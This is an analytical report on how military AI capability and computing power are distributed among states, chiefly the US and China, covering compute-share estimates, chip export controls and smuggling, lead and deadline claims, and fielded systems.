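# How Military AI Capability Is Spread Among States and How Long an Advantage Lasts

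## What military AI capability is and what a claim of advantage says

Military AI capability is what a state's armed forces can do in operations because of artificial intelligence (AI). It ranges from software that identifies vehicles in satellite photographs to drones that steer themselves through the last seconds of an attack. Stockpiled chips, company-owned models and published strategies count only to the extent that they change what the forces can do. States are very unequal in all of these, and governments, companies and scholars disagree about who is ahead, by how much and for how long. Their answers influence decisions about export controls, procurement and, at the extreme, whether to attack a rival before it grows stronger.

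*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses an older definition of military effectiveness: "the process by which armed forces convert resources into fighting power". Most disputes over an AI advantage are about how much is lost in that conversion.

### Four layers

Analysts call AI a "stack" because each part of the technology depends on the one below it. Four layers are enough to describe military AI.

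Compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is at the bottom. Armed forces need it during a war as well as before one. In the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, military use of AI peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, equates that with the daily output of about 80,000 heavy civilian users.

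Models are the layer above compute. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make them. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, a commercial model from the American company Anthropic, in the Iran war. Central Command accessed the model through the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from Palantir.

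The third layer is the organisation that adapts and uses a model: its people, data, training, security approvals and purchasing rules. More than 100,000 US personnel now use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On a smaller scale, technologists worked beside US Transportation Command staff during the war and built tools for them on the spot, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig stressed the importance of this layer by saying that a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut". He is quoted in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with security officials.

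Fielded systems, the top layer, are the equipment and software in service with units. The Chinese navy, for instance, is fitting the frigate Qinzhou with an algorithm that covers blind spots in its air defence.

### What armed forces use AI for

The most visible use is intelligence analysis and targeting, in which software searches images, messages and sensor readings for potential targets. In one test that Späth cites, 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. Command support tools help officers with the next step, choosing between courses of action. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool.

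In drones and other autonomous weapons, AI does some of the steering and aiming. Advanced Ukrainian drones carry a camera and a processor, so they can lock onto a moving vehicle and hit it even when jamming has cut the link to the pilot. In cyber operations, operators use models to look for software flaws, which they can then repair or exploit. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that it would be far harder for them to patch the Pentagon's own systems without Anthropic's model Mythos. In logistics, the US Army has a system that uses maintenance records and usage patterns to predict which equipment will fail, so that spare parts can arrive before the failure.

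### Leading in one layer, trailing in another

Each layer needs different inputs, so strength in one does not guarantee strength in the next. Compute requires capital, electricity and access to a handful of chip suppliers. Models require compute and talent, though a state that is behind can avoid much of the work by downloading an open-weight model or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. How fast organisations change depends on their rules and habits. Fielding requires factories that can produce airframes, batteries and munitions.

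China may trail the United States in military AI overall and still lead in one use of it. In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University says Chinese academics openly write that China cannot, for now, close the overall gap with the United States. A Taiwan-based analyst in the same article thinks China may already have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms. Chinese state television has shown one soldier supervising some 200 drones at once, though a televised test is weak evidence of what would happen in combat. The researcher and the analyst could both be right, because a swarm depends on drone production as much as on having the best model.

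Ukraine is a more extreme case. It trains no frontier models, yet *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats its war as the clearest example of a laboratory for AI-enabled fighting, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones. The United States has the best models in the world, but they are less useful to its forces while military suppliers cannot tell whether they may use them. In July 2026 the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, and within a month it told them to disregard the order for the time being.

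The gap between having a technology and using it well predates AI. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, writes that the Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships, while the Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield. Ding and Dafoe note that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity as Britain did.

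### Why a commercial technology behaves differently

Horowitz calls AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, with uses "as varied as shopping, agriculture, and stock trading". He contrasts it with stealth. Stealth aircraft came out of military programmes, in which the state paid for the research, kept the results secret and decided who could buy. AI's civilian uses attract private investment, which exceeded $109 billion in the United States in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*.

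A private supplier can attach conditions to a state's use of its models. Anthropic's attempt to restrict what the Pentagon did with its models led to the Air Force's confused orders. Rivals can also use the same models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese military researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, concludes that an adversary doesn't need to break into the Pentagon's networks when it can extract the abilities of the public models that the Pentagon's systems are built on. Even the Pentagon's own timetable starts from a model's public release, which is on the same date for everyone. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered that the latest models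 reach its forces within 30 days of that release.

Scholars disagree about whether AI's commercial origin narrows the military gaps between states. Horowitz thought it might, because the algorithms that militaries want should spread quickly if they stay close to civilian ones. He also allowed for the reverse, in case the most important military uses come out of defence laboratories or only the richest states can afford the compute. Ding and Dafoe reject the argument that commercial origin narrows the gaps. They point out that buying one dynamo did not electrify an army, and that the forces that gained most from electricity could draw engineers, firms and infrastructure from a strong civilian industry. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since Horowitz's argument concerns how fast algorithms spread and Ding and Dafoe's concerns how fast armies learn to use them. Späth describes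 a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models come close to each new frontier within months, but this is little evidence of how fast armies learn to use them.

Buying AI from abroad, rather than building it, makes a state dependent on its supplier. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare AI with air power, where a state that flies aircraft it cannot design or build depends on a foreign partner for as long as it flies them. They propose measuring the share of its compute and models that a state controls itself.

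### Which states matter

Späth writes that only the United States and China can hope for independent access to every layer, and Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". This is the main reason the two countries dominate the literature. Another is that much of the writing comes from Americans advising Washington, who see China as the main rival.

Other states matter for particular reasons. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, supplies almost all the machines that print them. Ukraine, Russia and Israel have used AI in combat on a scale few others can match. Israeli forces produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza before they had AI targeting systems, and around 100 a day with them. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope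 for an advantage in some part of the AI stack. A Chatham House paper, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), argues that defence spending and the desire for technological independence may weaken the dominance of the two leaders.

### Words for time

Claims about advantage are usually about time, and several different intervals are called a "lead". One is the model lag, which is six months if country A's best model reaches a given level of ability in January 2027 and country B's reaches it that July.

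Adoption time runs from when a model becomes available to a state until its armed forces use it effectively in operations. If A's forces reach that point in January 2028, A's adoption time is twelve months. The military lead is the time between when one state fields a military AI capability and when a rival fields an equivalent. If B's forces reach the same point in April 2028, A's military lead is three months, half the model lag. If B had adopted the model three months faster, A would have had no military lead despite having the better model.

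A window is a period in which a state is stronger relative to a rival than it expects to be later (a window of opportunity), or weaker (a window of vulnerability). The definition depends on what the state expects, so a state can act on a predicted shift in relative strength that never happens. A deadline claim is a claim that some action works only, or far better, before a stated date. A window does not imply a deadline, because a lead may shrink for years without any single date on which a given policy stops being worthwhile.

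### Taking a claim apart

A typical claim in this debate is that country A has two years to lock in its lead over country B. The claim combines five assertions, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes a careful version of it, saying that if the United States and its allies act now, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China.

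| What the sentence asserts | Evidence that bears on it | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in what | A named layer and a yardstick for it, such as chips, test scores, trained units or systems in service | Frontier models, resting on compute |
| Of what size | Dated comparisons of both states on that yardstick | At least several months now; 12 to 24 months if governments act |
| Closing at what rate | The same comparison, repeated over years | No rate; the window may not stay open for long |
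| Convertible into what | Adoption records, exercises, results in combat | Among other things, new military capabilities in the field within weeks |
| Improvable by what action | The effects of similar actions in the past, and the rival's response | Tighter chip controls, curbs on distillation, faster adoption |

People most easily confuse the first layer with the others. In The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), former National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan put the American lead in frontier AI development at about six months. The Department of War also claims a lead, but in "integrating this technology", which is a matter of organisation, so neither claim supports the other.

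The phrase "lock in" is slightly misleading about the size of the lead. It suggests keeping an existing lead, but Anthropic wants one two to four times as long as the one Sullivan described. Evidence that a six-month lead exists is not evidence that a two-year lead is achievable.

The most confusing part of a claim of advantage is the rate at which the gap is closing. A follower that matches every new model after six months can do so for a decade and still be six months behind, so "they catch up within months" gives the length of the lag but not whether it is shrinking. The gap can also widen in one layer while it narrows in another. Anthropic holds that the compute gap is widening, and blames smuggling, loopholes and distillation for the closeness of the models.

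The "two years" can also come from a forecast instead of a rate. Anthropic bases its date on the expectation that "transformative" AI, with the abilities of a whole country of geniuses, will arrive by 2028. Jeffrey Ding, replying in his newsletter (ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*), points out that the company's chief executive had earlier expected such systems in 2026 or 2027. When a forecast is pushed back, any deadline based on it is pushed back too, regardless of any change in the gap between the two countries.

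Anthropic and Ding disagree most about conversion. Anthropic expects a state to field a new capability in "weeks, not years"; Ding answers that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Loading a better model into a drone that units already fly may take weeks, while rebuilding a force around what the model makes possible may take decades. Even a quick conversion can give a state a real advantage in finding targets without giving it an advantage in winning wars. With Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month. Nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found no conclusive victory. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military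 victory".

The last item, the action, is the hardest to support because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Anthropic credits export controls with much of the American compute lead and cites Chinese AI executives who name chip scarcity as their main constraint. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that tighter controls would hold back, which is a reason to check its premises but not to dismiss them. Ding objects that controls may push China to build its own advanced chip industry. How much that matters depends on the conversion time. If AI transforms armed forces within two years, China's new chip plants would arrive too late to matter, but if it takes ten or more, they could undo the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

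## Measuring how concentrated computing power is

Analysts can measure compute better than any other layer, because AI chips are physical goods and a handful of companies design nearly all of them. Many public estimates of national shares come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that adds up different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit calculations per second.

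The main estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), is that 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), reporting on the same research in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, writes that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

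### Four ways to estimate a country's share

One method uses sales to estimate the world's total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, then multiplies each number by the chip's performance. This gives a world total but doesn't show where the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of it isn't running yet because data centres need time to install the chips.

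Ownership estimates use company filings, capital spending and analysts' reports to divide the world's AI chips among their buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the companies that own chips are often not the ones using them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Ownership also doesn't show where chips are located, so those in a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would count as American.

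Customs records work well for tracking AI chips because, as 何 notes, factories in Taiwan package almost all the advanced ones, so an analyst can follow shipments outward from one place. They work badly for chips in general because many arrive inside servers, phones and cars, and customs officers record only the finished product. The United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but reports only 3% of world chip imports, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Domestic production covers about another 10% of the world total, which leaves about half of American consumption unaccounted for.

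Transit through third countries causes a different error, because China records where its imports were made, while Taiwan records where it sent its exports. *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China.

The last method is to survey data centres. The best-known survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though it suggests that the distribution it finds among countries is still broadly right. Data centres are hard to count in China, where the largest tenant publishes no American-style annual accounts and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi,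 2026) notes that published estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity differ 15-fold. Its own count is over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States, but this includes data centres of every kind and measures electrical capacity, which is a poor guide to the chips inside.

### Why China has 5%, 10%, 15% or 18%

| China's share | What the estimate counts | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
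| Just over 5% | Computing power that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad |
| About 10% | Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | October 2026 | Capacity rented abroad |
| 15% | Performance of surveyed clusters in China | May 2025 | Most of the world's compute |
| About 18% | Number of AI chips | October 2026 | Differences in power between chips |

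The 18% and the 10% come from the same research. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. This gap has been attributed to weaker chip models and to export rules.

Smuggled chips explain part of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch's median estimate puts smuggled compute at about 3% of the world's total, and adding that to the ownership figure brings China's share to roughly 8%. Differences in dates and methods could account for the rest of the gap.

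The 15% figure for China's share comes from Epoch AI's survey of clusters, in which the United States had about three-quarters. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. That is reasonable for the amount of compute in China, but China's share could still be below 15%, since the survey also misses most American compute.

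The customs-based estimate of 10% is the best of the four for comparing states because it is recent, includes Chinese production and accounts for the computing power of each chip. The ownership figure is more useful for showing which states' companies control the hardware.

### The concentration index

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of each state's share of computing power. It equals 1 if one state holds everything and 0.5 if two states hold half each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same concentration.

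With the October shares, the United States contributes 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518 to the index and China contributes 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010. The index is therefore at least 0.53, equivalent to about 1.9 equal holders. This sum leaves out the states that hold the other 18%. They would add almost nothing if dozens of them each held a small share, and 0.03 if a single state held all 18%. The missing data therefore hardly affect the index, which must be between 0.53 and 0.56.

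A US share of 78% alone puts the index at 0.61 or higher, equivalent to at most 1.6 equal holders. This figure covers six months of new purchases, while the earlier 0.53 covers everything acquired since 2022, so the difference between them does not measure a rise in concentration. As a rough correction, if the records run to June 2026 and sales grew 2.5-fold a year throughout, the first half of 2026 supplied about 37% of the total. The US share of everything bought earlier must then have been a little under 70%, which gives an index of at least 0.47. Concentration has therefore probably risen, and the ownership data also point to a rise. However, both sets of estimates come from Epoch, and the 78% covers only one half-year.

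### Does smuggling change the answer?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The export-side estimate starts from indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. The China-side estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handles. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The combined estimate is 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

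The range is wide because nobody knows the detection rate. The researchers assumed it was between 10% and 80%, and based their median of 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in their database of diversions.

Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, so the total is 20 million. We can test the index by assuming that the customs figures missed every smuggled chip and moving those chips to China from either the American share or that of other states.

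| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Minimum index if they came out of the US share | Minimum index if they came out of other states' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 660,000 | 3.3% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 million | 8% | 0.44 | 0.55 |

In the most extreme case, the United States still holds 64% of the total, and computing power is as concentrated as if it were split equally among 2.3 holders. The test exaggerates the effect, because customs records probably already include some of the smuggled chips and the world total has grown since 2025.

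Smuggling affects the ratio between the two leaders much more than it affects the index. The United States has about seven times China's compute on the October figures, but only about four times as much if smugglers moved 1.6 million. As the last column shows, the index can rise while that gap narrows, because China gains at the expense of smaller holders. The ratio is therefore also useful for assessing the rivalry.

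A newer estimate is near the top of Epoch's range. Nanos and colleagues write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch's survey lists one planned American cluster with about the same power capacity at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, though older chips would deliver less computing for the same electricity.

### How chip controls work and leak

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export chips to China if they exceed set technical limits. The department extended the limits in 2023. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, on the grounds that their makers depend on American technology.

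Any technical limit gives companies a reason to build chips just below it. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market, and Washington restricted that too in April 2025. The early export rules also relied heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that manufacturers could understate this speed or leave it adjustable after sale. US officials also underestimated how far a developer could get by linking many weaker chips.

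Smugglers usually send chips through a third country. A company in Southeast Asia buys servers legally and passes them on, and selling them inside China breaks no Chinese law. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers. One possible remedy is location verification, which lets regulators check where a chip is. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, discusses its feasibility and cost with one of the researchers who assessed it.

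Some chips reach China legally. Washington now permits sales of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, on the condition that they do not divert chips or factory capacity from American customers. The Institute for Progress says the rule includes no method for judging whether sales meet this condition, and proposes one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

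About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). An H200 does as many calculations per second as an H100, so this stockpile is about as large, in computing power, as Epoch's median estimate of all smuggling through 2025. It is also hard to classify, because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China while United Nations trade data list it separately.

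Chinese companies can also rent computing power through remote access to foreign data centres. This would give them about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in the South China Morning Post that ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarises. The 2026 figure is roughly what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, but estimates based on customs data or ownership attribute all of this rented capacity to others.

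The US rule of 19 November 2026 came after that forecast. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

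The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a modern AI data centre contains. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

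The rule has at least one large gap. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but the bill has not become law.

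### Huawei's limits and everyone's dependence on Taiwan

China's main alternative to American chips is Huawei, which by early 2026 had overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power but was still a small producer by world standards. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each and concludes that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will be under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei plans much better chips by 2030, but its output could still fall relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia's is growing too.

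Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting up to 15,488 of them in a cluster. It cannot meet demand in China, and in September it shelved plans to sell abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment. That makes it one of China's largest, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

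China has enough electricity and land for every chip it can plausibly make, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The paper also reports that China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024.

The American share depends on factories that the United States does not control. A war over Taiwan would cut off most new advanced chips for everybody and leave each state with what it had already installed. China would suffer more from such shocks, at least economically. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruptions as the United States. China also has some leverage. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that it holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. More than 5% of the equipment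 and materials that American chipmakers buy also comes from China.

### States outside the leading pair

Everyone else shares about 18% of the compute acquired since 2022. The European Union has less than 5% of high-performance AI compute, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI cluster in operation.

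They attribute this to how quickly data centres can be built. They modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that a one-year delay costs an American project about $540 million, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, while a developer in the Netherlands may wait up to ten years for a grid connection. They want democracies to approve projects faster and to pool their energy, capital and supply chains in a "compute coalition". Money is also an obstacle. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American companies were on course to spend over $700 billion in 2026, which no group of middle powers could match.

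Planned projects could change the ranking. Epoch AI's survey lists gigawatt-scale plans in France, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for about 2030. It very roughly estimates the campus's capacity at 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The world total will be far larger by 2030, and many such plans are delayed or scaled back.

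It is also unclear whose compute the Abu Dhabi campus would count as, because an Emirati company will build it and run it with American partners. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the AI supply chain positions held by a country's companies from those hosted on its territory, across 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies hold nine positions and Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position establishes government control.

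### Do controls widen the gap or close it?

There is a strong case that controls will widen the gap over the next few years. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has fallen while the controls have been in place. Somala and Bye also find that the controls limit the most important ways Huawei could expand. The prediction that Huawei's output will fall to 1% of Nvidia's depends on Huawei losing access to foreign memory.

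Ding argues, against Anthropic, that controls push China to build its own industry. Huawei took first place in China because Nvidia's official sales stopped, and it can now sell everything it makes. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s suggests that it values this protected market. China has also made surprising technical progress. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well past the 14/16-nanometre limit that the controls were supposed to enforce.

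Both effects can occur together, because self-sufficiency measures the proportion of its own chips that China makes, while the gap is a difference in total computing power. China now makes a larger proportion of its chips but has a smaller share of total computing power. It is harder to say how much of the push for self-sufficiency the export controls caused, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues date China's state spending on chips, more than $150 billion in all, from 2014, eight years before the main controls. The future gap depends mainly on whether Huawei's suppliers can learn to make advanced memory and processors in quantity. The evidence favours a wide gap until 2028, but there is little evidence either way for the 2030s.

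### How much of it armed forces can use

Compute shares are an incomplete measure of hardware. Counting compute in H100-equivalents leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Compute shares are also a poor guide to how far one state's models lag behind another's, which is a matter of months.

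The most serious omission from national totals is how much compute each military can use. Private companies own most of the American total and have promised much of it to paying customers. No public data show what fraction either country's forces could use, and a difference in that fraction could outweigh the difference in totals. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese forces could use 10% of the compute in China and American forces 1% of the compute in the United States. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, China's forces would have 200,000 and America's 144,000, even though the United States would have about seven times as much compute overall.

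Armed forces may not need a large share of computing power. At its peak in the Iran war, the American military's AI use matched that of about 80,000 heavy civilian users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million users a month, according to Everlyn and colleagues, which suggests China could carry a military load of that size. Small users can also get around controls designed to limit a whole country. China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was among the blacklisted bodies that gained access to restricted chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Military demand would be much greater if forces ran thousands of AI agents around the clock or trained their own large models.

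Wartime access to computing power also depends on where the chips are. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a state relying on foreign compute could lose it in a crisis. Chinese companies can train a model on rented servers in Malaysia in peacetime, and the Chinese army can keep the finished model, but it could not count on those servers in a war with the United States. American allies face a milder version of this risk, because their forces would depend on companies that answer to the US government.

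## Counting what armed forces have fielded

Compute limits what a country's armed forces could do with AI. Finding out what they can do now requires an inventory of the systems in service. No government publishes a full one, so analysts piece it together from contracts, budgets, exercises, combat records and official statements.

Each entry needs a state, a military use, a quantity, a date and a status. Five statuses cover most cases: requested, bought, demonstrated, in service, and used in combat. Most inflated counts come from treating requested or demonstrated systems as if soldiers were already using them.

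### Which evidence to trust

Combat evidence is the most reliable, because an enemy is trying to make the system fail and outsiders can often see the result. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites open-source trackers that documented about 2,800 strikes up to mid-2024 by the Lancet, a Russian drone that dives into its target and explodes. Russia's claim that 77.7% of its Lancets hit is much weaker evidence, because outsiders cannot count the misses. Russian technical intelligence examined captured Ukrainian Bumblebee drones and reported components of "the highest quality", which is stronger evidence than similar praise from the manufacturer would be.

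Exercises are the next best source. They show people using a system, but the host chooses the conditions and the comparison. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the 20-person American targeting cell matched a 2,000-person one in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The larger cell operated in 2003, so the gain includes twenty years of ordinary progress in computers and networks as well as the effect of AI.

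Budget requests are weaker evidence than contracts because they show only that a military wants to pay for something, not that it has agreed to. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing strikes. Congress may grant less, and the money may buy something that arrives late or doesn't work.

Tenders are even weaker evidence of fielding, though they are often very specific. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. It warns that the requests do not show whether anyone developed a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it.

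Official statements and staged demonstrations are the weakest evidence of what a force has fielded. Statements that give dated figures are more useful than general descriptions, and admissions of weakness are usually more reliable than claims of strength, unless the speaker is seeking funding.

### How announcements inflate a count

Chinese drone swarms show how an analyst could count systems as fielded without evidence that they are in service. One PLA tender asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The state-owned electronics company CETC advertises a system that it says lets one person control 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). On 20 January 2026, Chinese state television reported a test by a military university in which one soldier controlled more than 200.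 None of this is evidence that a combat unit has a swarm in service.

News coverage adds to the error by repeating the same source. *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026), Defense News and DroneXL (2026) all describe the same January broadcast, so they count as one piece of evidence. The same applies to accounts of the war in Iran, almost all of which repeat the Pentagon and White House figure of 13,000 targets struck by the United States.

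Counting American plans as fielded systems also inflates the totals. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems and produced only hundreds. The US Army wants at least a million drones by 2028 but is acquiring about 50,000, so counting the planned number would overstate the total by a factor of about 20. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon also missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and, as of August, had said nothing about their status.

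Percentage increases can mislead. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives three Pentagon figures for the growth in Maven use during the Iran war: 38% on unclassified networks, 89% on classified ones and 4,425% for peak daily use in tokens. The last figure is so large because use started low. If it rose by 4,425% to 20 billion tokens a day, it began at about 440 million, which is what some 1,800 heavy civilian users consume.

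### An inventory by military use

States are strong in different uses of military AI, so the table lists the best-documented cases by use. A single national ranking would hide these differences.

| Use | State | Quantity and date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | United States | More than 100,000 users, September 2026; 13,000 targets in 38 days | Used in combat; numbers are official |
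| Targeting software | Israel | About 100 targets a day in Gaza | Used in combat; rate is claimed |
| Targeting and command software | China | 2,857 AI-related contract awards of all kinds, 2023–24 | Bought; use unknown |
| Battlefield software | Russia | Three named tools, quantities unknown | Used in combat; AI content unclear |
| Long-range targeting network | China | Unknown | Parts shown in public; working network is claimed |
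| Machine vision in drones | Ukraine | More than 1,000 Bumblebee flights by spring 2025, thousands since | Used in combat |
| Machine vision in drones | Russia | About 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024; share using AI unknown | Used in combat |
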